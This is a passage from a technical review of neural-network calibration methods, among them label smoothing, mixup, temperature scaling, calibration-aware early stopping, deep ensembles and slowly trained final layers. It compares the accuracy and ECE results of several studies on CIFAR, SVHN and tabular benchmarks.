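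Other remedies change training. *A Survey on Mixup Augmentations and Beyond* (2024) describes RankMixup, which adds a loss that keeps confidence lower on blended images than on the originals. Zhu and colleagues train for flat minima, meaning weights that can change slightly without making correct predictions wrong. They report that this improves both calibration and the separation of correct from incorrect predictions.

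### Tuning the strength

Many comparisons use a default strength without checking it. Pearce collected published results for label smoothing with a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100. One group reported an ECE of 0.110 at $\alpha=0.05$, and another reported 0.023 at $\alpha=0.1$. The training recipes also differed, but the gap is too large to treat label smoothing as a single baseline.

Pearce's alternative adjusts the smoothing strength during training. After each epoch, it splits the ECE on 5,000 validation images into the parts from overconfident and underconfident bins, then adds half the difference to the current strength, so smoothing increases if the network is overconfident. The cells below give accuracy and ECE, with the final strength in brackets.

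| Data | Network | Cross-entropy | Smoothing, fixed at 0.05 | Smoothing, adjusted | Mixup, fixed at 0.2 | Mixup, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-11 | 90.10%, 0.069 | 90.65%, 0.041 | 90.18%, 0.047 (0.053) | 90.90%, 0.073 | 90.62%, 0.020 (0.100) |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 93.58%, 0.040 | 93.92%, 0.040 | 93.91%, 0.028 (0.033) | 93.91%, 0.052 | 93.94%, 0.025 (0.097) |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-11 | 66.24%, 0.191 | 67.59%, 0.033 | 67.07%, 0.020 (0.036) | 68.00%, 0.035 | 67.58%, 0.020 (0.186) |
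| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 71.91%, 0.152 | 73.48%, 0.056 | 73.33%, 0.022 (0.027) | 73.46%, 0.030 | 73.77%, 0.015 (0.177) |

At the default strength, mixup made both CIFAR-10 networks worse calibrated than plain cross-entropy because it left them underconfident. Halving the strength brought ECE well below the cross-entropy level. Accuracy differed by at most 0.52 points between the two strengths, which is within test-set noise for separately trained networks at these accuracies, so changing the strength in this range mainly affects calibration.

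Pearce also reports better results than temperature scaling, but that comparison is weak. Temperature scaling leaves accuracy unchanged, yet the scaled and unscaled networks differ in accuracy by up to 0.19 points, so they cannot be the same networks. The scaled networks' remaining calibration error was also entirely in one direction, which suggests badly fitted temperatures.

The experiments did not measure AUROC, so they don't show how well the adjusted networks rank their predictions. In Xia and colleagues' analysis, the harm is proportional to $\alpha$, so $\alpha = 0.03$ should do less harm than $\alpha = 0.1$.

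### When both networks get post-hoc calibration

In *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021) applied the same post-hoc calibration to networks trained with and without regularisation. They used a 32-layer ResNet on house numbers (SVHN) and both CIFAR datasets, and a small convolutional network on 20 Newsgroups. They compared plain cross-entropy against label smoothing, focal loss and an L1 penalty on the size of the logits, averaging five runs. For each method and dataset, they chose the regularisation strength that gave the lowest ECE on the test data.

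Each cell lists ECE before post-hoc calibration, after temperature scaling, and after histogram binning. The binning adjusted only the predicted class's confidence, so accuracy did not change.

| Data | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | L1 penalty | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.030, 0.007, 0.007 | 0.018, 0.014, 0.007 | 0.019, 0.012, 0.007 | 0.010, 0.008, 0.010 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.064, 0.010, 0.007 | 0.027, 0.025, 0.009 | 0.029, 0.027, 0.012 | 0.030, 0.014, 0.017 |
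| CIFAR-100 | 0.195, 0.014, 0.013 | 0.023, 0.014, 0.020 | 0.081, 0.039, 0.016 | 0.023, 0.021, 0.018 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.208, 0.031, 0.025 | 0.059, 0.052, 0.027 | 0.133, 0.027, 0.026 | 0.038, 0.038, 0.032 |

Before post-hoc calibration, models trained with cross-entropy were the worst calibrated on every dataset. After temperature scaling, they were the best calibrated on SVHN and CIFAR-10 and level with label smoothing on CIFAR-100. After histogram binning, they had the lowest ECE on all four datasets, though by tiny margins on SVHN and 20 Newsgroups.

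The regularised networks were no more accurate. On CIFAR-100, cross-entropy reached 64.64% accuracy, label smoothing 63.73% and focal loss 60.36%. On 20 Newsgroups, focal loss reduced accuracy by almost 14 points. These drops are much larger than in other studies, probably because Wang and colleagues chose regularisation strengths by ECE alone, which gave a focal-loss $\gamma$ of 5 on both datasets.

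That choice also affects the comparison after temperature scaling, because the strength that gives the lowest raw ECE may not be the best one to combine with a temperature. Mukhoti and colleagues' 2020 results support the same conclusion for label smoothing. After scaling, label-smoothing networks had a higher ECE than cross-entropy networks on all eight combinations of CIFAR dataset and architecture. They found the opposite for focal loss, so Wang and colleagues' result does not extend to every regulariser.

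Their explanation is that regularisation erases information about how hard each image is. For each training image, they recorded the epoch from which the network classified it correctly until training ended, and they treated images learned late as hard. With cross-entropy, the top logits covered a wide range. Label smoothing and the L1 penalty compressed them into a narrow range where easy and hard images overlapped. Temperature scaling can widen that range again, but it cannot separate images with the same logits.

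As a further test, Wang and colleagues reversed focal loss so that confident examples count for more:

$$\mathcal L=-(1+p)^{\gamma}\log p$$

This made the networks even more overconfident in most cases. But after temperature scaling, their ECE was lower than that of networks trained with cross-entropy on both CIFAR datasets, and accuracy was about the same. With histogram binning, their ECE was lower only on CIFAR-100.

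## Stopping training at the best-calibrated checkpoint

One can train with plain cross-entropy and the original labels, save a copy of the network (a checkpoint) after every epoch, and keep one from before the network became overconfident. But accuracy often keeps improving after calibration starts to get worse, so the best-calibrated checkpoint may not be an accurate one.

### How accuracy and NLL come apart

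Once the true class has the largest logit, raising that logit further lowers cross-entropy without changing the prediction. Mukhoti and colleagues point out that the loss reaches its minimum only with infinitely large weights, so further training tends to enlarge them. The logits on new images grow too, including on images the network misclassifies.

Suppose a two-class network classifies every training image and 95% of test images correctly, and the gap between its two logits is the same size on every image.

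| Logit gap | Confidence | Training loss | Test accuracy | Test NLL | Test ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 95% | 0.227 | 0.069 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 95% | 0.218 | 0.032 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 95% | 0.400 | 0.050 |

Training loss falls from each row of the table to the next. As the gap grows from 4 to 8, the penalty on a correctly classified test image shrinks from 0.018 to almost zero, while the penalty on a misclassified one doubles from 4 to 8. Test NLL is lowest at a gap of 2.94, where confidence is 0.95.

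In real networks the predicted classes change as well, so accuracy can rise while NLL gets worse. Guo and colleagues tracked a 110-layer ResNet with stochastic depth during training on CIFAR-100. At epoch 250 they cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, to a tenth of its value. Test error and test NLL both dropped immediately, but NLL then climbed for the rest of training while test error fell from 29% to 27%.

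Mukhoti and colleagues saw the same reversal in a 50-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs, with learning rate cuts at epochs 150 and 250. Test NLL and ECE both rose after epoch 150. NLL on the correctly classified test images kept falling, so the whole rise in NLL came from the misclassified ones, as in the table.

This has theoretical support in a much simpler model. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a linear classifier with enough parameters to fit its training data perfectly. As training continues, the direction of the classifier's weight vector converges, but its length grows without limit. The test loss also goes to infinity, whereas the test loss of a classifier stopped early approaches the best possible value.

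Weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training, has the same property as training time. When Guo and colleagues varied it, calibration kept improving well past the amount that gave the best accuracy.

### Choosing a checkpoint by its ECE

Mukhoti and colleagues tested early stopping on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50. From each training run, they picked the checkpoints with the lowest validation ECE, NLL and error, then evaluated each checkpoint on the test images. The last row gives results for the fully trained network after temperature scaling, taken from their main results.

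| Checkpoint | Cross-entropy: epoch | Error | ECE | FLSD-53: epoch | Error | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest validation ECE | 151 | 7.34% | 0.0169 | 257 | 5.52% | 0.0085 |
| Lowest validation NLL | 153 | 6.69% | 0.0228 | 266 | 5.34% | 0.0133 |
| Lowest validation error | 344 | 5.00% | 0.0446 | 343 | 4.99% | 0.0143 |
| End of training | 350 | 4.95% | 0.0435 | 350 | 4.98% | 0.0155 |
| End of training, scaled | 350 | 4.95% | 0.0135 | 350 | 4.98% | 0.0095 |

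With cross-entropy, choosing the checkpoint by ECE cut the test ECE by about 60% but lowered accuracy by 2.39 points, or 239 more mistakes on 10,000 images. The drop is about seven standard errors, so test-set noise cannot explain it, although it comes from a single training run. Choosing by NLL lowered accuracy by 1.74 points.

Mukhoti and colleagues conclude that no way of stopping early gives both the best calibration and the best accuracy. That holds here among unscaled checkpoints, but the temperature-scaled final network in the last row has a lower ECE than the checkpoint chosen for its ECE, and it loses no accuracy. Finding the best-calibrated checkpoint requires held-out labels, which are also enough to fit a temperature, so stopping by ECE had no advantage for this network. With focal loss, stopping by ECE lost less accuracy, 0.54 points, and gave an ECE only 0.001 below that of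 the scaled final network.

Stopping early may have lost so much accuracy because the checkpoints in the table came soon after cuts in the learning rate. Epochs 151 and 153 come just after the first cut, and epochs 257 and 266 come soon after the second. The cross-entropy network stopped at epoch 151 had barely begun training with small steps, which usually brings a large share of the final accuracy. With a smoother learning-rate schedule, stopping early might lose less accuracy.

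Choosing a checkpoint by ECE alone can result in very low accuracy. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026) tested this on OfficeHome, an image dataset of everyday objects in 65 classes. The chosen checkpoints had an average ECE of 0.0004 and an accuracy of 2.96%, compared with 0.0277 and 76.14% when checkpoints were chosen by accuracy. In 94% of runs, the network had its lowest ECE before the first training step. At that point it spreads its probability almost evenly across the classes, so its confidence is about as low as its accuracy.

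A weakness of selecting checkpoints by validation accuracy is that it ignores confidence. *Do Not Imitate, Reinforce* (2026) compared selection by validation accuracy with selection by validation NLL on CIFAR-10 and other image sets, and found that the choice affected calibration more than accuracy. Selection by accuracy favoured checkpoints that predicted the same classes with more extreme probabilities.

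### The frontier of a single training recipe

In *Consistent and Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Proper Calibration Errors*, Popordanoska, Gruber and colleagues (2023) plotted this conflict between accuracy and calibration for a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. They measured accuracy and calibration error at every tenth epoch of a 250-epoch run and averaged each over four random seeds. They marked the Pareto-optimal snapshots, which no other snapshot beat on one measure without doing worse on the other. Gruber's 2025 thesis reprints the chart.

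The marked snapshots form a frontier. For someone who has to use one of these 25 snapshots unchanged, choosing one that is not on the frontier would be a mistake. If the frontier has several points, the most accurate snapshot was not the best calibrated.

The marked points are the best trade-offs between the two measures only among the snapshots in the chart, although Popordanoska and colleagues describe them as the best possible. The chart includes no networks trained with another loss and no recalibrated snapshots. Temperature scaling would not change any snapshot's accuracy and would usually lower its calibration error, so the whole frontier would move. In the same study, temperature scaling of fully trained VGG-16 networks left accuracy at 93.26%, halved the calibration error associated with NLL, and cut the calibration error associated with the Brier score by a fifth.

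The frontier is also coarse, because a snapshot every tenth epoch would miss a short-lived optimum like the one at epoch 151 in the ResNet-50 run. Because the measurements are noisy, two equally good snapshots can easily both land on the frontier if one scores slightly better on accuracy and the other on calibration.

In a second experiment, Popordanoska and colleagues trained a VGG-16 to sort breast tissue images into two classes and split its validation loss into calibration and refinement. Late in training, the loss rose while accuracy stayed constant and refinement hardly changed. The increase was almost all calibration error, which can be corrected after training.

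### Refine first, calibrate afterwards

Berta and colleagues turn this observation into a stopping rule in *Rethinking Early Stopping*. Ordinary early stopping keeps the epoch with the lowest validation NLL, which is the sum of calibration error and refinement error. If the two reach their minima at different epochs, the epoch with the lowest sum may minimize neither. Recalibration can remove calibration error after training, but they prove that no function applied to a network's outputs can lower refinement error, so training should stop at the epoch where refinement error is lowest.

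The obstacle is measuring it. Refinement error equals the lowest loss that any function of the outputs could achieve, but with a few thousand held-out images the best such function would simply memorise the labels. Berta and colleagues therefore restrict the search to temperature scaling, which has little room to overfit. The rule then works like this:

1. Set aside part of the training data (10% on CIFAR) and train on the rest.
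2. After every epoch $t$, compute the logits $z_i^{(t)}$ of the $n$ held-out images and fit a temperature to them.
3. Record the held-out NLL after scaling:

$$\hat R_t=\min_{T>0}\;-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\,\mathrm{softmax}\bigl(z_i^{(t)}/T\bigr)_{y_i}$$

4. When training ends, return to the epoch with the lowest $\hat R_t$ and use that checkpoint with its fitted temperature.

Suppose an early checkpoint of the two-class network above is 93% accurate and perfectly calibrated, with a confidence of 0.93 on every image. Its NLL is 0.254. A late checkpoint is 95% accurate with a logit gap of 8, which gives it an NLL of 0.400, so ordinary early stopping would choose the early one. Dividing the late checkpoint's logits by 2.72 lowers its confidence to 0.95 and its NLL to 0.199. Scaling doesn't lower the early checkpoint's NLL, so the new rule chooses the late one.

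Fitting a temperature after every epoch has to be fast and reliable, so Berta and colleagues use bisection, halving the search interval 30 times. They search over the logarithm of the scaling factor, which keeps the temperature positive. If the network classifies every held-out image correctly, the best temperature is zero, which would make its confidence 1 everywhere. To prevent this, they mix the predictions with a uniform distribution over the classes, which gets a small weight of $1/(n+1)$.

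*Post-Hoc Reversal* (Ranjan, Garg and colleagues, 2024) had already found this benefit by experiment. It chose epochs by their loss after several adjustments, including temperature scaling and combining networks. On a version of CIFAR-10 with error-prone human labels, the loss was lowest around epoch 10 before adjustment and at epoch 30 after it. The later checkpoint had a higher loss than the earlier one before adjustment (1.189 against 1.040) but a lower loss afterwards (0.888 against 0.931).

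### When the two minima differ in theory

In the linear classifier on two bell-shaped classes, the direction of the weight vector determines accuracy and its length determines confidence. Berta and colleagues show that refinement error also depends only on direction, and that it falls whenever the error rate falls. In this model, the checkpoint with the best refinement is therefore also the most accurate, and rescaling its weights removes all the calibration error without changing its accuracy.

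They then ask whether ordinary training would reach that point by itself. For logistic regression with many features, they calculate both errors as functions of the regularisation strength, which stands in for training time. The two errors are usually lowest at different strengths. In an example with half as many features as training examples and a best possible error rate of 10%, choosing the strength with the lowest refinement error and then rescaling lowers cross-entropy by 2%. In other cases the reduction reaches 25%.

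Whether calibration or refinement reaches its best value first during training depends on the data. If most features are about equally informative, calibration is usually best at stronger regularisation than refinement is, which corresponds to stopping earlier. Berta and colleagues see this pattern in image classification. If a few informative features are mixed with many useless ones, refinement reaches its best value first, and a network stopped then may not yet have reached its best calibration.

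### Results on images

Berta and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet and a Wide ResNet ten times each on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (house numbers). They temperature-scaled every chosen checkpoint, so the comparison isolates the effect of the stopping rule. Each table cell gives accuracy, NLL and ECE on the test images.

| Data | Network | Stopped by NLL | Stopped by accuracy | Stopped by scaled NLL |
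|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 94.6%, 0.161, 0.006 | 95.1%, 0.155, 0.007 | 95.1%, 0.154, 0.007 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9%, 0.123, 0.006 | 96.4%, 0.122, 0.006 | 96.3%, 0.120, 0.007 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 73.2%, 1.015, 0.019 | 73.1%, 1.001, 0.018 | 73.0%, 0.983, 0.016 |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet | 78.4%, 0.798, 0.020 | 78.6%, 0.791, 0.020 | 78.5%, 0.771, 0.016 |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 96.9%, 0.120, 0.006 | 96.9%, 0.124, 0.006 | 97.0%, 0.119, 0.006 |
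| SVHN | Wide ResNet | 97.3%, 0.109, 0.007 | 97.3%, 0.112, 0.008 | 97.3%, 0.109, 0.007 |

On CIFAR-10, stopping by plain NLL lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 0.5 points. The 95% confidence intervals over the ten runs extend at most 0.2 points either way and do not overlap. Temperature scaling could not recover the lost accuracy, but the new rule did, with practically the same ECE. On CIFAR-100, the differences in accuracy are within the noise, but the new rule gave a 3% lower NLL and a slightly lower ECE. On SVHN, the choice of rule made little difference.

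The new rule's advantage over stopping by accuracy is smaller. Accuracy differs by at most 0.1 points in every row. The new rule always gives a lower NLL, but the margin is clear only on CIFAR-100. Picking the most accurate checkpoint and then applying temperature scaling therefore gives most of the benefit. Stopping by the plain Brier score, which doesn't require fitting a temperature after each epoch, did just as well on CIFAR-10 but gave a higher NLL on CIFAR-100.

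Berta and colleagues note that the learning-rate schedule and the strength of regularisation affect how calibration error develops. They turned weight decay off to widen the gap between the two minima in the training curve that opens their paper, so a well-regularised network may have less to gain.

### Results on tabular data

For the tabular tests, Berta and colleagues used 196 datasets with 1,000 to 100,000 examples each. They tested two neural networks and XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. They trained on 64% of each dataset, held out 16% and tested on 20%. For each of five random splits, they tried 30 random configurations and used the stopping criterion to choose both the configuration and the epoch.

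On the 65 datasets with at least 10,000 examples, temperature scaling lowered test NLL in most cases, and choosing the checkpoint by its validation NLL after scaling (scaled NLL) lowered it further. Choosing by accuracy often left a high NLL even after scaling. Choosing by scaled NLL also gave better average accuracy than choosing by plain NLL, and in some cases better accuracy than choosing by accuracy. This can happen because validation accuracy is noisy, since it counts only right and wrong answers, while NLL uses the predicted probabilities.

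### What the rule needs from held-out data

The same held-out examples choose the checkpoint and fit its temperature. This reuse makes the held-out score look too good, but doesn't affect the test results above. On the larger tabular datasets, a five-fold version that measured the loss only on examples not used to fit the temperature did no better, so the reuse seems harmless when there is only one number to fit.

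Small held-out sets are a bigger problem because, among hundreds of checkpoints, the one with the lowest score may have got it by chance. The gains on tabular data became clear only at about 10,000 examples, of which 1,600 were held out, and results on smaller datasets were very noisy. For small datasets, Berta and colleagues suggest cross-validation, averaging several models or a more strongly regularised calibrator.

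Larger held-out sets leave fewer images for training, which can lose some of the accuracy that the stopping rule saves. Training to the end avoids the need for a large set, since a few hundred images may be enough to fit the temperature alone. In Mukhoti and colleagues' cross-entropy run, no early checkpoint in the table was more accurate than the final network.

The rule is also limited by its use of a single temperature. If a network is biased towards some classes, $\hat R_t$ includes the resulting error as lost refinement, even though a more flexible calibrator could remove it. If the test images differ from the held-out ones, a late checkpoint is riskier for calibration because it depends more on a temperature that may no longer fit.

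## Ensembles and jointly trained calibrators, reported to improve both

An ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of several separately trained networks, which often improves both accuracy and calibration. Some recent papers report improving both with a single network, by retraining its last layers or training them more slowly than the rest.

### Why averaging works

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, trained $M$ copies of the same network that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training data. They then averaged the copies' probabilities for each class $k$:

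$$\bar p_k=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_{m,k}$$

"Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles" recommends an ensemble of $M=5$ networks. Training each network on its own random resample of the data, a standard method with decision trees, made the results worse. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and deep networks usually do better with more data.

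Averaging networks' predictions can raise accuracy if the networks make different mistakes. In Jordan's CIFAR-10 runs, two identically trained networks each misclassified about 5.6% of test images. Exactly one of the two was right on about 4% of the images, so each network correctly classified over a third of the images the other got wrong.

Averaging also lowers confidence. For any image,

$$\max_k\bar p_k\;\le\;\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\max_k p_{m,k}$$

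so the ensemble's confidence never exceeds the average confidence of its members. The two are equal only when the members share a top class. Suppose three networks give "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, and the rest goes to "dog". Their average confidence is 0.87, but the ensemble predicts cat with confidence 0.67.

If the members are overconfident, an ensemble therefore narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy by lowering confidence and usually raising accuracy. NLL also improves because the negative log is convex, which makes the ensemble's penalty on each image at most the average of its members' penalties. In the example, the ensemble's penalty is 0.41 against an average of 0.61 if the image shows a cat, and 1.10 against 1.61 if it shows a dog. Accuracy and ECE have no such guarantee.

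### What five networks gain, and what they cost

The original work has no accuracy results on CIFAR. It used CIFAR-10 only as unfamiliar images for networks trained on house numbers, where the ensemble was suitably less certain. Its largest accuracy test used Inception, a convolutional network, on ImageNet:

| Networks | Accuracy | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.83% | 0.959 | 0.317 |
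| 2 | 79.54% | 0.867 | 0.294 |
| 5 | 80.90% | 0.809 | 0.280 |
| 10 | 81.33% | 0.789 | 0.275 |

Adding a second network gives more than half of the gain from using five, and doubling from five to ten adds only 0.43 points. Training, storage and computation per prediction all grow in proportion to $M$, although the networks can train in parallel. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggest training a single smaller network to imitate the ensemble when memory is limited.

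In *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (Wen, Jerfel and colleagues, 2020), an ensemble of four Wide ResNet-28-10 networks reached 96.66% accuracy with an ECE of 0.008 on CIFAR-10, and 82.7% with an ECE of 0.021 on CIFAR-100. Karandikar and colleagues' single networks of the same design reached 95.5% and 78.7% accuracy. The training recipes differ, so the gaps of 1.2 and 4.0 points only roughly indicate how much accuracy the ensemble added.

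BatchEnsemble saves storage by sharing one weight matrix per layer among its members. Each member multiplies this matrix, entry by entry, by a matrix built from its own two short vectors. Four members need little more storage than one network, and they reached accuracies of 96.22% and 81.85%.

### Adding mixup makes an ensemble underconfident

Mixup, which trains on blended images with blended labels, usually raises a single network's accuracy and lowers its confidence. Wen and colleagues trained every member of their ensembles with it. In the table, each cell gives accuracy and ECE, and the last column shows their proposed fix.

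| Data | Ensemble | No mixup | Mixup | Class-adjusted mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Four separate networks | 96.66%, 0.008 | 97.11%, 0.062 | 96.95%, 0.019 |
| CIFAR-10 | BatchEnsemble | 96.22%, 0.018 | 96.98%, 0.064 | 96.94%, 0.012 |
| CIFAR-100 | Four separate networks | 82.7%, 0.021 | 83.90%, 0.094 | 83.68%, 0.052 |
| CIFAR-100 | BatchEnsemble | 81.85%, 0.028 | 83.12%, 0.097 | 83.02%, 0.023 |

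Mixup raised accuracy in every row and made ECE three to eight times as large. The inequality above explains how this can happen. If the members' average confidence equals their average accuracy, an ensemble that is more accurate than its members must be underconfident by at least the accuracy it gained. Members trained with mixup are already underconfident, and averaging their predictions makes the ensemble more so. If the CIFAR-100 ensemble of separate networks was underconfident in every bin, its average confidence was about 74.5%, compared with an accuracy of 83.9%.

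Wen and colleagues used a mixup strength of 1, which makes every mixing proportion equally likely and gave the best result in their search. They saw the same harm with label smoothing, particularly at strengths of 0.2 and above, and attributed it to soft labels in general. But soft labels can't be the only cause, because AugMix, which distorts images but keeps their labels, raised the ECE of the separately trained CIFAR-100 ensemble from 0.021 to 0.051.

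Wen and colleagues' fix, CAMixup, compares confidence with accuracy for each class on held-out images after every epoch, and applies mixup only to classes where the network is overconfident. It applied mixup to cats and dogs in more than 80% of epochs, but to cars and ships in fewer than 10%. For BatchEnsemble, this keeps nearly all the accuracy and gives a lower ECE than training without mixup. They acknowledge that ensembles of separate networks are still worse calibrated with CAMixup than without mixup.

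Temperature scaling, which Rahul Rahaman and Alexandre Thiery proposed for the same problem in 2020, is a simpler remedy. Applying a temperature below 1 to the averaged prediction raises confidence without changing any predicted class, so the ensemble would keep its 97.11% accuracy. The apparent trade-off between accuracy and calibration is then mostly a result of leaving out this final rescaling.

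The lower confidence can also be useful. On artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images, where networks tend to be overconfident, mixup raised the separate networks' accuracy from 76.8% to 83.3% and lowered ECE from 0.098 to 0.080. Someone who expects degraded images might therefore prefer the ensemble trained with mixup, even though it looks worse on clean images.

Data augmentation doesn't have to worsen calibration, even on clean images. *Diverse Ensembles Improve Calibration* (2020) trains each ensemble member with a different augmentation, mixes in some unaltered images, and reports better accuracy and calibration.

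### Retraining only the last layers

Two-stage training is meant to correct the confidence of a single network. In *Decoupling Feature Extraction and Classification Layers for Calibrated Neural Networks*, Jordahn and Olmos (2024) first train the whole network with cross-entropy. They then freeze the layers that turn an image into features, replace the final classifier with three small layers, and train only those new layers on the same images with the same loss.

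A variational version adds noise. For each image $x$, the new layers output the mean and spread of a bell-shaped distribution $q(z\mid x)$ over the last hidden features $z$, draw a sample from it, and classify the sample. The loss to minimise is, up to a weight on the second term,

$$-\mathbb E_{q(z\mid x)}\bigl[\log p(y\mid z)\bigr]+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\bigr)$$

The first term is cross-entropy averaged over the noise. The second keeps the features of every image close to the same standard Gaussian distribution, which makes it harder to push them far from the class boundaries. At test time, the method averages predictions from ten samples.

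| Data | Network | Accuracy: one stage, two-stage, variational | ECE: one stage, two-stage, variational |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 92.53%, 92.59%, 92.58% | 0.059, 0.022, 0.013 |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 71.56%, 71.26%, 71.93% | 0.217, 0.071, 0.058 |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer | 82.56%, 82.30%, 82.84% | 0.137, 0.018, 0.012 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small convolutional | 72.48%, 70.77%, 75.95% | 0.010, 0.008, 0.033 |

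For the three large networks, accuracy hardly changed and ECE fell by more than 60%. The small network did not overfit, so it had little overconfidence to remove. Plain two-stage training lowered its accuracy by 1.7 points, while the variational version raised accuracy by 3.5 points but tripled ECE.

Training the enlarged CIFAR-10 network in a single stage gave an ECE of 0.067, slightly worse than the original, so the extra layers do not explain the improvement. Jordahn and Olmos suggest that a classifier working on frozen features can no longer move images arbitrarily far from the class boundaries. Early stopping probably helps too. The plain second stage reached its best validation loss after 1.2 epochs on average, which left little time for the new layers' weights to become large enough to produce extreme confidence.

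The reported advantage over temperature scaling is doubtful. Temperature scaling left the CIFAR-100 network with an ECE of 0.152, whereas it reduced the ECE of Guo and colleagues' Wide ResNet from 0.150 to 0.023, so the CIFAR-100 network's temperature was probably badly fitted. The advantage also depends on the size of the last hidden layer. The CIFAR-10 result above comes from the best of six sizes. With the largest, two-stage training had an ECE of 0.040, hardly better than the 0.044 of the temperature-scaled network.

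### Calibration in One Go

Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026), in *Calibration in One Go*, drop the second stage. They split the network's parameters into a calibrator, $\theta_{\mathrm{cal}}$, and everything else, $\theta_{\mathrm{train}}$, and update both on every batch $B_t$ of training images:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{cal}}^{t+1}=\theta_{\mathrm{cal}}^{t}-\lambda_c\sum_{i\in B_t}\nabla_{\theta_{\mathrm{cal}}}\mathcal L_i$$

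$$\theta_{\mathrm{train}}^{t+1}=\theta_{\mathrm{train}}^{t}-\lambda_f\sum_{i\in B_t}\nabla_{\theta_{\mathrm{train}}}\mathcal L_i,\qquad \lambda_c<\lambda_f$$

Here $\mathcal L_i$ is the cross-entropy on image $i$, and the two $\lambda$s are learning rates. The calibrator can be an added temperature or matrix, but the recommended version uses the network's own final layer instead. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-101, that layer's learning rate is 100 times smaller than the rest of the network's.

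They derive this from a two-level problem known as a Stackelberg game. The outer level chooses the calibrator, taking into account how the best settings for the rest of the network would change in response. To reduce computation, they use the same loss and the same images at both levels. Two levels that minimise the same loss have the same best solution as ordinary training, so any benefit must come from the path training takes or from where it stops. One plausible mechanism is that a slowly trained final layer keeps its weights, and so the logits, from growing.

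The main experiments train a ResNet-101 from scratch with five random seeds. "Corrupted" columns give accuracy on artificially degraded test images.

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | NLL | Corrupted | CIFAR-100 accuracy | NLL | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 90.50% | 0.64 | 74.28% | 65.04% | 2.98 | 45.85% |
| Temperature scaling | 90.50% | 0.38 | 74.28% | 65.04% | 1.78 | 45.85% |
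| Slow final layer | 89.94% | 0.38 | 68.80% | 70.46% | 1.08 | 44.09% |
| Slow final layer, label smoothing | 89.92% | 0.38 | 69.31% | 72.67% | 1.31 | 44.92% |
| Variational two-stage | 90.31% | 0.34 | 73.91% | 52.71% | 1.81 | 38.44% |

With the slow final layer, accuracy on CIFAR-100 rises by 5.4 points, about nine standard errors over the five seeds. NLL falls by almost two-thirds, and ECE falls from 0.266 to 0.080.

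CIFAR-10 is less kind to it. Accuracy slips by 0.56 points, and temperature scaling reaches the same NLL without losing any. (Post-hoc matrix scaling did better still there, with 90.74% and 0.28, though it collapsed on CIFAR-100.)

On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, accuracy fell by 5.5 points, ten times the loss on clean images. On CIFAR-100, a network that gained 5.4 points on clean images lost 1.8 points on corrupted ones.

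### Does the gain depend on a weak baseline?

The ResNet-101's 65% accuracy with cross-entropy is low for CIFAR-100. Mukhoti and colleagues' ResNet-110 reached 77.3%, and most networks in the earlier studies with modern training recipes start between about 77% and 79%. Even after its gain, the ResNet-101 is seven points below that ResNet-110.

The training settings suggest why. Kalampalikis and colleagues trained the baselines with a learning rate of 0.0001. In the ResNet-101 with a slow final layer, the other layers started at 0.001, and a schedule divided both their rate and the final layer's by ten every ten epochs. After 30 epochs, both rates were a thousandth of their starting values, so training had practically stopped. A higher starting rate can raise accuracy, and ending training early can prevent overconfidence, even without a slow final layer. The comparison doesn't include a network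 with the same fast rate and schedule in every layer, which would show whether the slow final layer made the difference.

Their appendix repeats the experiment with a Wide ResNet-28-10, and a separate test uses a small vision transformer.

| Data | Network | Accuracy, cross-entropy | Accuracy, slow final layer | Change | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-101 | 65.04% | 70.46% | +5.42 | 2.98 → 1.08 |
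| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 69.49% | 67.89% | −1.60 | 2.33 → 1.19 |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer | 73.51% | 74.97% | +1.46 | 0.81 → 0.76 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-101 | 90.50% | 89.94% | −0.56 | 0.64 → 0.38 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 91.33% | 88.88% | −2.45 | 0.53 → 0.36 |

On both datasets, the change in accuracy gets worse as the baseline gets stronger. Five comparisons across three architectures are too few to establish a rule, but the Wide ResNet result is enough to reject the claim that the method raises accuracy in general. Its accuracy drop on CIFAR-10 is about eight standard errors over the seeds. It also lost 6.8 points on corrupted CIFAR-10, so the hidden loss of accuracy was not limited to the ResNet-101. Kalampalikis and colleagues describe the Wide ResNet results as consistent with the main ones. That is fair for NLL, which improved every time, but wrong for accuracy.

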